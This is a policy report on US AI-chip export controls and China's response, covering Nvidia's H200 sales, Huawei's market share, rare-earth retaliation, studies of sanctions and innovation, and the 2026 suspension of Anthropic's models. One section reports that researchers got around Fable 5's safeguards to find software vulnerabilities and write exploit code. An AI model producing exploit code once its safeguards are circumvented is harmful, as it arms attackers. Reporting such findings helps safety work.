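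By then the Chinese government had become the larger obstacle. It required companies to seek approval before importing the chips, and for months it approved hardly any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). That month Chinese officials decided to allow limited purchases. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought the aim was to ease a temporary shortage of chips for training models, and that self-sufficiency remained the goal.

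In August the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences. The United States reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. It had sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of them in the previous quarter.

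Chinese companies wanted the chips much more than their government did. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia product that American rules still allowed.

### How much computing power China obtained

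The research firm IDC counted 2.008 million AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard (2026). Nvidia was still the largest supplier with 678,000, or 34 percent, but shipped 44 percent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 percent, up from just over 300,000. The next largest were Alibaba's chip unit T-Head with 7 percent, Cambricon with 5 percent and Baidu's Kunlunxin with 4 percent.

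Other estimates show Nvidia falling further. In June the brokerage Bernstein predicted that Nvidia's share would drop from about 40 percent in 2025 to 8 percent in 2026, while Huawei's would reach about 50 percent, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). IDC put Nvidia's 2025 share at 55 percent, about 15 points above Bernstein's figure, as Dünya's *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor* (2026) reports. One difficulty in measuring these shares is that smuggled sales go unreported, and IDC did not say which Nvidia models it counted or whether it included smuggled chips.

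Chinese chips have so far mostly replaced Nvidia's rather than added to them. IDC's growth rates imply that suppliers shipped about 1.9 million accelerators in the first half of 2025, so the total has since grown by only about 5 percent. Shipments of graphics processors, the chips most widely used for training, fell 26 percent to 991,000, while shipments of other accelerators, many of them better suited to inference, rose nearly 80 percent.

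A market share measured in units also counts every chip equally, although the best chip in the table below has more than 20 times the theoretical performance of the weakest. The TPP figures for the H200, B200 and B300 come from the National Law Review article, and those for the H20 and Huawei's Ascend chips are derived from published specifications and estimates.

| Accelerator | Maker | Approximate TPP | Number needed to match one B300 |
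|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 2,400 | 23 |
| Ascend 950PR | Huawei | 8,000 | 7 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 12,500 | 4 |
| H200 | Nvidia | 15,800 | 3 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 36,000 | 1.5 |
| B300 | Nvidia | 54,000 | 1 |

By this measure, the accelerators Huawei shipped in those six months would equal between 85,000 and 130,000 B300s, depending on the mix of models. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong had more computing power than that. Even if every accelerator shipped in China in the first half of 2026 had been as powerful as an H200, together they would have equaled fewer than 600,000 B300s, and many were much weaker.

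TPP measures a chip's peak speed, but how much of that speed a developer can use depends on memory, software and the connections between chips. ABC News reports that analysts consider Huawei's Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures. CNA, however, reports that Chinese chips have yet to match some of the H200's capabilities, especially for training with Nvidia's software. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking thousands of chips into one system, but this takes more electricity and more chips for the same job, and China is short of chips.

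Huawei cannot easily make many more accelerators. It depends on Chinese factories that lack the best tools, and one of them, SMIC, was already short of capacity in late 2026. Some of Huawei's earlier supply came from abroad. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made processor in a Huawei accelerator, and TSMC cut off the Chinese design company that had ordered it. Memory also limits production, because Chinese manufacturers have only recently started to make high-bandwidth memory. Huawei said in September 2025 that the Ascend 950 would use memory of its own design.

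### Why Chinese buyers switched

Three causes could explain the move from Nvidia to Huawei: the American controls, the Chinese government's discouragement of foreign chips, and plans for self-reliance that it had made years earlier.

China's plans to make its own chips predate the controls. The government set up a chip fund in 2014 and a year later launched *Made in China 2025*, which aimed for domestic suppliers to provide 70 percent of core components and materials by 2025. Cambricon was founded in 2016, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. But most customers did not want Chinese chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. Even if he exaggerates, China's internet companies were still unwilling, after eight years of subsidies, to rewrite their software for slower chips while they could buy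 better ones.

The American controls gave large customers a reason to use Huawei's software. Their use and fault reports made it worthwhile for Huawei to improve the software. The timing supports this explanation, although Huawei had been under separate American restrictions since 2019 and would have kept working on independent supplies anyway.

Few H200s entered China in 2026, even though the United States had agreed to sell them, because the Chinese government withheld approval. If American controls had been the only barrier, sales should have jumped in January. Prices on the unofficial market show that companies would have bought many more chips. The Chinese government's policy was itself partly a response to the earlier controls. The United States had banned the H20 and then allowed it again within months, so officials in Beijing had good reason to doubt that any American supply would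 last.

The older, simpler chips used in cars and household appliances offer a rough comparison. The American controls left China largely free to buy the tools for making them, and Chinese companies expanded quickly in that sector too. Without any controls, the Chinese government would probably still have pursued self-reliance in AI chips, but it is much less likely that Huawei would have shipped over half a million accelerators in six months.

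### Whether the controls worked

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. The controls have done well by that standard. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's annual output of AI computing power was about 5 percent of Nvidia's and would fall to about 2 percent in 2027. He argues that Huawei has to improve with largely the same tools, while Nvidia moves to better manufacturing every year or two. SMIC introduced 7-nanometre-class chips in 2022 and had improved on them only modestly by the end of 2025, when TSMC was starting production at 2 nanometres.

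Chinese developers have confirmed that the chip shortage hurts them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. His statement is better evidence than American officials' claims because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the policy's effect.

China has trailed the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. Chinese companies rented foreign chips, bought smuggled ones and wrote more efficient software, and American companies accuse some of them of copying the answers of American models. These methods let China obtain more advanced AI than its own factories could support. The United States began to block several of them only in late 2026. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the gap between leading American and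 Chinese models could now widen through 2027.

Huang, the most prominent critic of the controls, argues that they forced Nvidia to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei. The lost sales leave Nvidia with less to spend on research and Huawei with more. Chinese programmers who learn Huawei's software also have less reason to write for Nvidia's, so Nvidia may keep losing sales after the controls end. In time, Huawei could sell its systems abroad. Some evidence supports this view. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks shipped more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and He Hui of the research firm Omdia says China "now believes in its own self-sufficiency".

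Nvidia would profit from looser rules, but that does not make Huang wrong. A bigger weakness is his assumption that the Chinese government would have let Nvidia keep the market. The H200 episode suggests that by 2026 it would not have, although it might have been more relaxed if the United States had never cut anyone off. The US government has also tried to limit Huawei's sales abroad. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating American rules (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025).

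Much of this disagreement is about timing. A shortage of computing power now may be worth a stronger Huawei in the 2030s if the next few years of AI development matter most, but it may not be if the competition lasts for decades. The evidence so far favours the defenders of the controls on quantity, since China has fewer advanced chips than it would have bought on an open market and Huawei's growth has not come close to making up the difference. The critics have the better case on Huawei's market share and on the Chinese government's determination to manage without American suppliers.

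### Retaliation with minerals

China's first large countermeasure was a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, just after BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium but mines only 36 percent of its antimony, according to US Geological Survey figures in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). American buyers could get some supplies through other countries. China won no visible concession, and the Biden administration issued more chip rules the following month.

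The rare-earth controls of April 2025 were much more effective. They came in response to President Trump's tariffs, not to a chip rule, and required exporters to obtain licences for seven rare earths. These metals go into the strong magnets used in electric motors, aircraft and missiles. The licences covered exports to every country, so American companies could not avoid the controls by buying through a third country. Within weeks some carmakers had stopped production lines for lack of magnets. The United States then restricted sales of chip-design software to China, but lifted that restriction in July after China agreed to speed up the licences. This was a limited gain for China, since it only reversed a measure that was a few weeks old.

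China won further concessions in the autumn. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed ones. In early October the Chinese government broadened its rare-earth controls and claimed authority over some goods made abroad with Chinese materials, much as the United States does with goods made using American technology. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. Later that month he met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and the two governments agreed to a truce. China suspended the new controls and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, each for a year (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

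This is the clearest case of Chinese retaliation removing an American export control. Permission to sell H200s came about six weeks later and may also have resulted from the retaliation, but Huang's lobbying explains it equally well. The truce did not restore China's access to the best chips, advanced tools or high-bandwidth memory.

China also kept many of its export controls. Exporters still need licences and the ban on sales to the American military remains, according to Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The government can therefore slow shipments again without announcing a new policy.

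In January 2026 China used similar pressure on Japan. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which might allow Japan to use force. China responded by banning exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military and to any user that would strengthen it. The dispute was about Taiwan, but Japan was also a partner in the controls on chipmaking tools. Takaichi refused to withdraw the remark and won a large majority in an election in February. Japan was less vulnerable than it had been in 2010, when China held back shipments of rare earths, because it had since found other suppliers. In late November 2026 it was still unclear whether China would give Japan the relief it had given the United States, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

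In June 2026 China listed American firms, a narrower measure than a ban on a whole class of minerals. The listing did not end the truce or prevent the next major American chip rule, which came that November.

The United States issued its November rule on overseas data centres three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The rule tested how far China could use its minerals to deter US chip controls. China's commerce ministry threatened counter-measures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A week later, it extended the suspension of its minerals ban until 27 January 2027.

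In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia García-Herrero attributes this restraint to China's need for the truce, which she thinks new rare-earth controls would destroy. She thinks China's better option was to work through Trump and the officials around him who were friendlier to chip sales. China therefore gains most from threatening to withhold minerals without actually doing so. The threat helped to remove the Affiliates Rule, but it did not stop the United States from closing the data-centre route. The truce runs out on 10 January 2027, when both governments will have to decide again which of their controls to keep suspended.

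## What firm-level studies find about export controls and innovation

Huawei's growth since 2022 cannot show whether export controls make an excluded country more innovative, because nobody can observe how the company would have done if it had kept its access to American technology. Economists have therefore compared Chinese firms that lost access to foreign technology with similar firms that kept it. The two most detailed studies reached opposite results. In one, firms cut off from certain American products spent more on research and filed more patents. In the other, firms on an American blacklist filed fewer and weaker patents.

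### Comparing changes

Both studies use a method that economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose that a new rule cuts off one group of importers from foreign parts and leaves a similar group alone. These invented figures show how many patents each group files per year for every hundred firms:

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that lost access | 10 | 16 | +6 |
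| Firms that kept access | 8 | 11 | +3 |

After the rule, the first group files five more patents than the second, but it was already two ahead. Its filings rise by six, from ten to 16, but the second group's also rise by three, so some of that growth would probably have happened anyway. The method subtracts the second group's increase from the first group's, giving an estimated effect of 6 − 3 = 3 patents, or 30 percent of the first group's original ten.

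This estimate is correct only if both groups would have gained three patents without the rule. Researchers cannot test that directly, but they can check whether the groups' patent counts moved in parallel in earlier years. The method can also overstate the country's overall gain if the first group hires engineers away from the second.

### The 2007 rule on military end use

In July 2006 the US government disclosed a draft rule, later known as the China Military Catch-All Rule, that covered 77 categories of dual-use goods. American exporters would need a licence if they knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would put the goods to military use. After companies objected, officials dropped 18 categories. The rule took effect for the other 59 in June 2007.

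*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with those that had imported only the dropped products. The study follows about 10,400 firms in total until 2013.

The rule reduced trade more than its wording might suggest, because many exporters could not tell which buyers had military ties and stopped selling to avoid the risk. Compared with the other group, affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent. Their total imports of these goods fell by 55.4 percent, so suppliers in other countries replaced only part of the lost supply.

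The affected firms then increased their research and development (R&D) spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent, again relative to the comparison group. Patents related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1 percent and other patents by 41.6 percent, which suggests that the firms did more than replace the parts they had lost. Even so, their sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent.

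Liu and colleagues also looked at 1,321 Chinese manufacturers that supplied the affected firms and worked in the same industries as the controlled goods. These suppliers' patents in controlled technologies more than quadrupled, rising by 0.07 per firm, which implies an increase from about two patents a year for every hundred suppliers to about nine. The records of who supplied whom begin only in 2014, seven years after the rule, so some of these companies may have won their customers because they had already become more innovative.

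The rise in patents related to the controlled goods is the most robust result. It held when Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, and when they used a third method, which had a much smaller sample because it required complete records. The increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant in the matched sample, and the increase in total patents was no longer significant in the smaller sample.

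Some doubt remains because officials did not drop the 18 categories at random. They considered how useful each product was to an army, how much of it American firms exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. The Chinese government had adopted a 15-year plan in 2006 to promote home-grown technology. If the plan's money went mainly to militarily useful fields, it could explain some of the difference between the two groups. Liu and colleagues allow for tariffs, trade growth and state ownership, but those adjustments would not account for research subsidies.

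### Firms on the Entity List

The Entity List is harsher because it restricts a named firm's access to nearly all American technology. In the World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) identified 182 listed Chinese firms in a worldwide patent database and compared them with unlisted firms in the same sectors that had similar patent histories. Their main estimates cover firms added to the list between 2013 and 2019.

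After they were listed, firms filed 9.9 percent fewer patents than the comparison group. The fall was 14 percent when Cao and colleagues weighted patents by how often later inventors cited them, a rough measure of quality. Applications to the American and European patent offices or through the international system fell by about 16 percent. The size of the fall in total patents is less certain than its direction, because two other statistical methods put it at 21 and 24 percent.

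The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Listed firms without American partners filed more patents than before, mainly because they patented in more years. Cao and colleagues conclude that the list harmed firms by cutting them off from American knowledge. That is plausible, but firms with American partners probably also bought more American components and sold more abroad, so the partnerships may partly reflect this wider dependence.

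The list also affected unlisted Chinese firms in the same technology fields, which filed about 7 percent fewer patents. American firms in those fields showed no overall change in patenting, but those that had worked with Chinese inventors also patented less.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examines the finances of 149 listed firms between 2012 and 2024. On average, listing reduced a firm's revenue by 58 percent, its employment by 33 percent and its total assets by 36 percent. It had no significant effect on solvency, but the sample excludes firms that stopped reporting within three years of being listed, including any that closed, so the average harm may have been greater.

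A firm that loses more than half its revenue has less to spend on research, which fits the fall in patents that Cao and colleagues found. But Albertson and colleagues mention four studies from 2024 and 2025 in which listed firms improved their innovation performance, filed more patents or had higher R&D intensity, which is research spending as a share of sales. R&D intensity is misleading here, because if a company's revenue fell by 58 percent and its research budget stayed the same, its R&D intensity would rise to 2.4 times its previous level. The rise in patents is stronger evidence, since patent counts aren't measured relative to revenue.

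Some Chinese business groups may also have moved research out of the listed company. Albertson and colleagues cite He and Lyu, who find that unlisted companies innovate more when another member of their group is added to the list. Cao and colleagues identified affiliates by name, so they could have missed subsidiaries with unfamiliar names.

### Patents as a measure of capability

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention. Patent counts therefore show what firms chose to claim, which can differ from what they can make. Chinese applicants filed fewer than 140,000 applications a year in the 1990s. In 2022 they filed nearly 1.6 million, only about 120,000 of them abroad. Chinese technology improved greatly over that time, but local governments also subsidised applications, which encouraged firms to patent trivial ideas.

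The two main studies count patents differently. Liu and colleagues include utility models, a cheaper kind of Chinese patent for minor improvements, which examiners check much less thoroughly. Cao and colleagues leave them out. Including utility models could inflate the gains that Liu and colleagues find after the 2007 rule, although they also find an increase in invention patents that examiners later granted.

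Foreign patents are usually a better sign of quality because they cost more and face stricter examination. But companies normally seek patents where they expect to sell. A listed firm that has lost its American customers has less reason to file in the United States, even if its research is as good as before. Some of the fall in international applications is therefore due to lost markets rather than weaker research.

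Patents also leave out much of what matters in manufacturing. Companies keep many production methods secret, and a firm that the US government suspects of supplying the Chinese army has extra reason to do so. A chipmaker can hold thousands of patents and still make a large share of its chips defective, because reliable production depends on experience that patents don't describe.

### Why the two main studies disagree

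| | Liu and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What firms lost | Certain American products | Most American technology |
| When they lost it | 2007 | 2013–2019 |
| Firms affected | Importers of 59 kinds of goods | Firms named on the Entity List |
| Patents counted | Chinese applications, including minor improvements | Inventions only, filed anywhere |
| Change in total patents | +41% | −10% |
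| Change upstream | Suppliers' patents in controlled fields more than quadrupled | Modest rise |

The results probably differ mainly because the controls differed in severity. An importer affected by the 2007 rule lost particular inputs and about 3 percent of its sales, so it had a technical problem to solve and still had the money to work on it. A firm on the Entity List could lose its American research partners and most of its revenue. Severity does not fully explain the difference, however, because four studies find more innovation among listed firms.

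How the studies count patents explains less. Leaving out foreign applications would make the results for listed firms look better, but those firms' total patents also fell, and most of Chinese firms' patents are domestic.

The World Bank study found almost no fall in total patents among the technically strongest listed firms, those in the top tenth of their industry by patent stock, though their international applications still declined. Firms also lost less in sectors where China was closer to the technological frontier. Cao and colleagues measure this by China's share of the two countries' most valuable patents, those filed in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan. Their estimates imply that the loss disappears when China's share reaches about 20 percent, compared with an average of 15 percent in the listed firms' sectors.

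Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, seem to find the reverse. They used patents that Chinese and foreign inventors filed in each other's countries to track knowledge flows across some 39,000 narrow technology fields from 2015 to 2020. Tensions between the United States and China reduced the flow in only a limited number of fields, which tended to be those where the gap between the two countries was small. The two findings are compatible, since American restrictions may have reduced exchange most where China was catching up, while Chinese firms in those fields were the best prepared to continue alone.

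Subsidies are the hardest influence to separate from the effect of export controls. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, cites research by Han, Jiang and Mei showing that the Chinese government used subsidies to boost innovation and reduce the effect of the American controls. According to a study that Albertson and colleagues cite, sanctioned Russian firms after 2014 imported less but increased their revenue and capital, and their government had compensated them with subsidies, contracts and loans. Comparing firms before and after a control therefore measures the combined effect of the control and the government's response. This helps predict how a country like China will respond, but it does not show that losing a supplier is enough to make a firm inventive. A poorer government might not be able to pay for the same response.

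### Gains upstream

The two main studies disagree about the firms that lost access, but both find gains upstream, among firms that provide what the affected firms need. Liu and colleagues found gains among companies that sold goods to the affected importers. Cao and colleagues looked at technology fields instead, and classed a field as upstream if inventors in the sanctioned fields had cited its patents. They found that after the sanctions, Chinese firms in upstream fields patented more, while those in downstream fields, which build on the sanctioned technology, patented less.

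When export controls remove a foreign seller, its Chinese competitors gain customers that previously had little reason to try their products. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, found such a shift in records of which companies buy from one another. Chinese firms under American controls formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers from other countries earned more.

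However, the upstream gains may not have been at the frontier. The World Bank study found them in total patents but found no significant increase in high-technology or international patents.

### Costs for the country that imposes the controls

Crosignani and colleagues mainly studied the American suppliers of Chinese firms subject to export controls. These suppliers stopped selling to the targeted firms, as the government intended, but they also dropped other Chinese customers, probably because they feared these customers would pass the goods on. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or in friendly countries. Their revenue, profits and employment fell.

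When the government announced the controls, the share prices of affected suppliers fell 2.5 percent more than the market would explain, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier and $130 billion in total. These losses reflect what investors expected the controls to cost over all future years. More American firms now face such costs, since the share of US exports under controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, according to *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

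The Center for Strategic and International Studies published a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, one of the researchers, in *Back & Forth 5*. The reply accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales but argues that those companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. The worst outcome, it argues, is for foreign firms to take over the sales and help China reach the frontier anyway. The finding that foreign suppliers gained business partly supports that concern. It also suggests that the United States bears much of the burden of a control even when its allies have not joined, and benefits less from it.

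China had a comparable experience when it tightened its limits on rare earth exports after a territorial dispute with Japan in 2010. Prices outside China rose to between 10 and 45 times their previous level. China relaxed the limits in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) found a surge of patents outside China for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them. Carmakers such as Toyota and Honda announced work on products that needed less of them.

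Foreign industries that relied heavily on rare earths also increased their exports faster than other industries. Between 2010 and 2018, an industry one standard deviation more sensitive to rare-earth supply than average had 0.35 percentage points of extra export growth a year. Similar industries in China did not have this extra growth, although they had plenty of rare earths.

Alfaro and colleagues explain this with a model in which rare earths are hard to replace with other inputs, so a jump in their price makes it very profitable to invent ways to use less of them. In the model, China gains from its restrictions and buyers lose heavily if technology stays fixed, but almost all of the buyers' loss disappears once they have had time to innovate. The innovation after 2010 did not end buyers' dependence on China, however, and China's 2025 controls still halted production at some foreign carmakers.

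### How far the results apply to advanced chips

None of these studies tests the controls on advanced chips that began in October 2022. Liu and colleagues' data end in 2013, and Cao and colleagues' data end in 2021. Albertson and colleagues have data up to 2024, but they study the listing of individual firms and say their results do not cover controls on whole classes of chips.

The 2007 rule is the closest match in legal form, since it also restricted products. But it covered dozens of ordinary industrial categories, and importers could still get some of the goods elsewhere. China has no other source for ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, and an increase of seven patents a year per hundred suppliers is far short of what building one would take. The 2007 results are therefore good evidence that Chinese firms will try to replace what they have lost, but weak evidence that they will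 soon succeed with the items that are hardest to replace.

A broader study suggests that Chinese researchers are well equipped to innovate under export controls. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito (2026) searched 6.4 million Chinese patents for scientific phrases from earlier research papers. They did not count citations because Chinese patents disproportionately cite Chinese-language papers. Papers from China accounted for 1 percent of the matches in 2000 and 26 percent by 2025, while the American share fell from 32 percent to 17 percent. China was also ahead in semiconductors and AI, but not in quantum technology, biotechnology or high-performance computing.

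A Chinese paper may repeat an American discovery, so it also matters where an idea first appeared. In 2025, 46 percent of phrases less than ten years old came first from China and 12 percent from the United States. Older ideas still came far more often from the United States.

Chen and Esposito conclude that restricting access to American science is losing its effect. Their data support this for published science, although a shared phrase does not prove that an inventor used a particular paper. The data do not show that export controls caused the change, which began long before most of the controls. The conclusion also does not extend easily to machinery. Chinese physicists can understand how extreme ultraviolet light prints a chip and publish good papers about it, but Chinese factories still lack the mirrors, light sources and practical experience to print chips this way reliably.

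For chips, the upstream results suggest that Chinese makers of tools, materials and memory should benefit most from the controls, because Chinese chip factories now have to buy from them. Chinese AI developers are downstream and should suffer from worse or scarcer chips, at least at first. The rare-earth study suggests that they will respond by learning to train models with less computing power, as some Chinese companies have already done. But American developers can adopt many of the same methods and run them on more and better chips, so greater efficiency will not necessarily close the gap.

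## Friendly states with limited access to American AI

The United States has limited access to its AI technology for friendly countries as well as for its rival, China. In January 2025 the US government announced caps on the advanced chips that most countries could buy, including 17 members of the European Union, but it dropped the caps before they took effect. In June 2026 it barred all foreigners from the two newest models of the American AI company Anthropic, then lifted the ban after eighteen days. Neither measure lasted long enough to show how long-term exclusion affects a friendly state, but both show how such states react when they learn that they could lose access.

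### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last full week in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The administration wanted to stop China from getting chips through other countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and close allies. The rule sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
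|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan | No national cap |
| Middle | Most of the world, including Poland, Switzerland and Israel | Licences, up to a national cap |
| Third | China, Russia, Iran and others under American arms embargoes | Almost none |

The cap for each middle-tier country was 790 million TPP, the US measure of chip performance, for 2025 to 2027 combined, or about 50,000 Nvidia H200s at 15,832 TPP each. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 H200s per buyer each year did not count towards the cap, and data-centre companies that met American security standards could apply for higher limits. The rule also required a licence to send the parameters of the most advanced closed models outside the first tier, but it did not cover open-weight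 models.

The cap was small by the standards of 2026. In March of that year, the Chinese internet company ByteDance was working on a project in Malaysia with about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to Reuters figures cited by the Internet Governance Project. At roughly 36,000 TPP per chip, the project totals almost 1.3 billion TPP, well over the three-year cap for all of Malaysia.

Ten EU members were in the first tier. The other 17 were in the middle tier: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Fourteen of them were NATO allies of the United States. A company in Warsaw would have faced limits that a competitor in Berlin would not, although both belong to the EU's single market. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected at once, saying that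 the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and no threat to its security. The Polish government also protested.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, which the Commerce Department said "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The department also said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. The Europeans had made the same complaint, but Nvidia had also campaigned against the rule, so it is unclear how much the European objections influenced the decision.

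### Eighteen days without Anthropic's newest models

Anthropic released two versions of one model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is for general use and has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

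Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The government did not publish the letter. According to Just Security, the most likely legal basis is a 2018 export-control law that lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used one to cut off every foreigner.

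The reason was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests were sound, foreigners could get the capability described in the report from other models despite the order.

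On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models for testing. Foreign organisations that had been using Mythos 5 still had to wait while Anthropic discussed their access with American officials.

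### How allies interpreted the order

The EU negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos. It received an offer in early June but lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). European officials then had to take the matter to the White House because the decision was no longer Anthropic's. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to TNW's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Close technical cooperation did not protect Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release.

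Opinions differed on what the Americans had intended. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one member of the House of Lords saw no hidden agenda, since the American government had responded to security flaws and American companies had lost access too. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, thought in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that Washington had deliberately targeted foreigners and was extending its containment of China from chips to models.

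Both views had some evidence. The order named only foreigners, and Americans got Mythos 5 back first. But a government that wanted to weaken its allies would be unlikely to give up after eighteen days. Under balance-of-threat theory, allies would have little reason to look for new partners unless they believed the United States was deliberately containing them.

Even under the kinder interpretation, allies could not predict the next order. In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the US government's request. G7 leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable systems. Chatham House expects such a scheme to increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries with access and those without.

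### Whether users switched to Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models are the obvious substitute. They are cheap, and anyone who has downloaded one can run it without permission. The newsletter AI Central's *Tug-of-War* argues that the suspension gave companies an immediate reason to try them. Its main evidence comes from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many models and counts the tokens, or small pieces of text, that each one processes.

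Chinese models handled 4.5 percent of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025, according to CNBC figures cited by Park (2026). From 8 February 2026 their share was at least 30 percent every week and peaked at 46 percent. In July it was about 60 percent, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

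Much of the increase therefore came at least four months before the order. The order may have contributed to the later rise to 60 percent, but the share was already climbing fast, and the two news organisations may have counted differently. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable, and Anthropic's older models kept working, so few companies can have built anything that depended on it. If the order made companies switch, it was mainly because they feared another one.

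Price is a simpler explanation. AI Central mentions the start-up Lindy, which moved all its work to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 in June. According to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), Lindy's founder called the switch "a very, very simple business decision" and said that Anthropic had cost the company more than its payroll and that DeepSeek was ten times cheaper.

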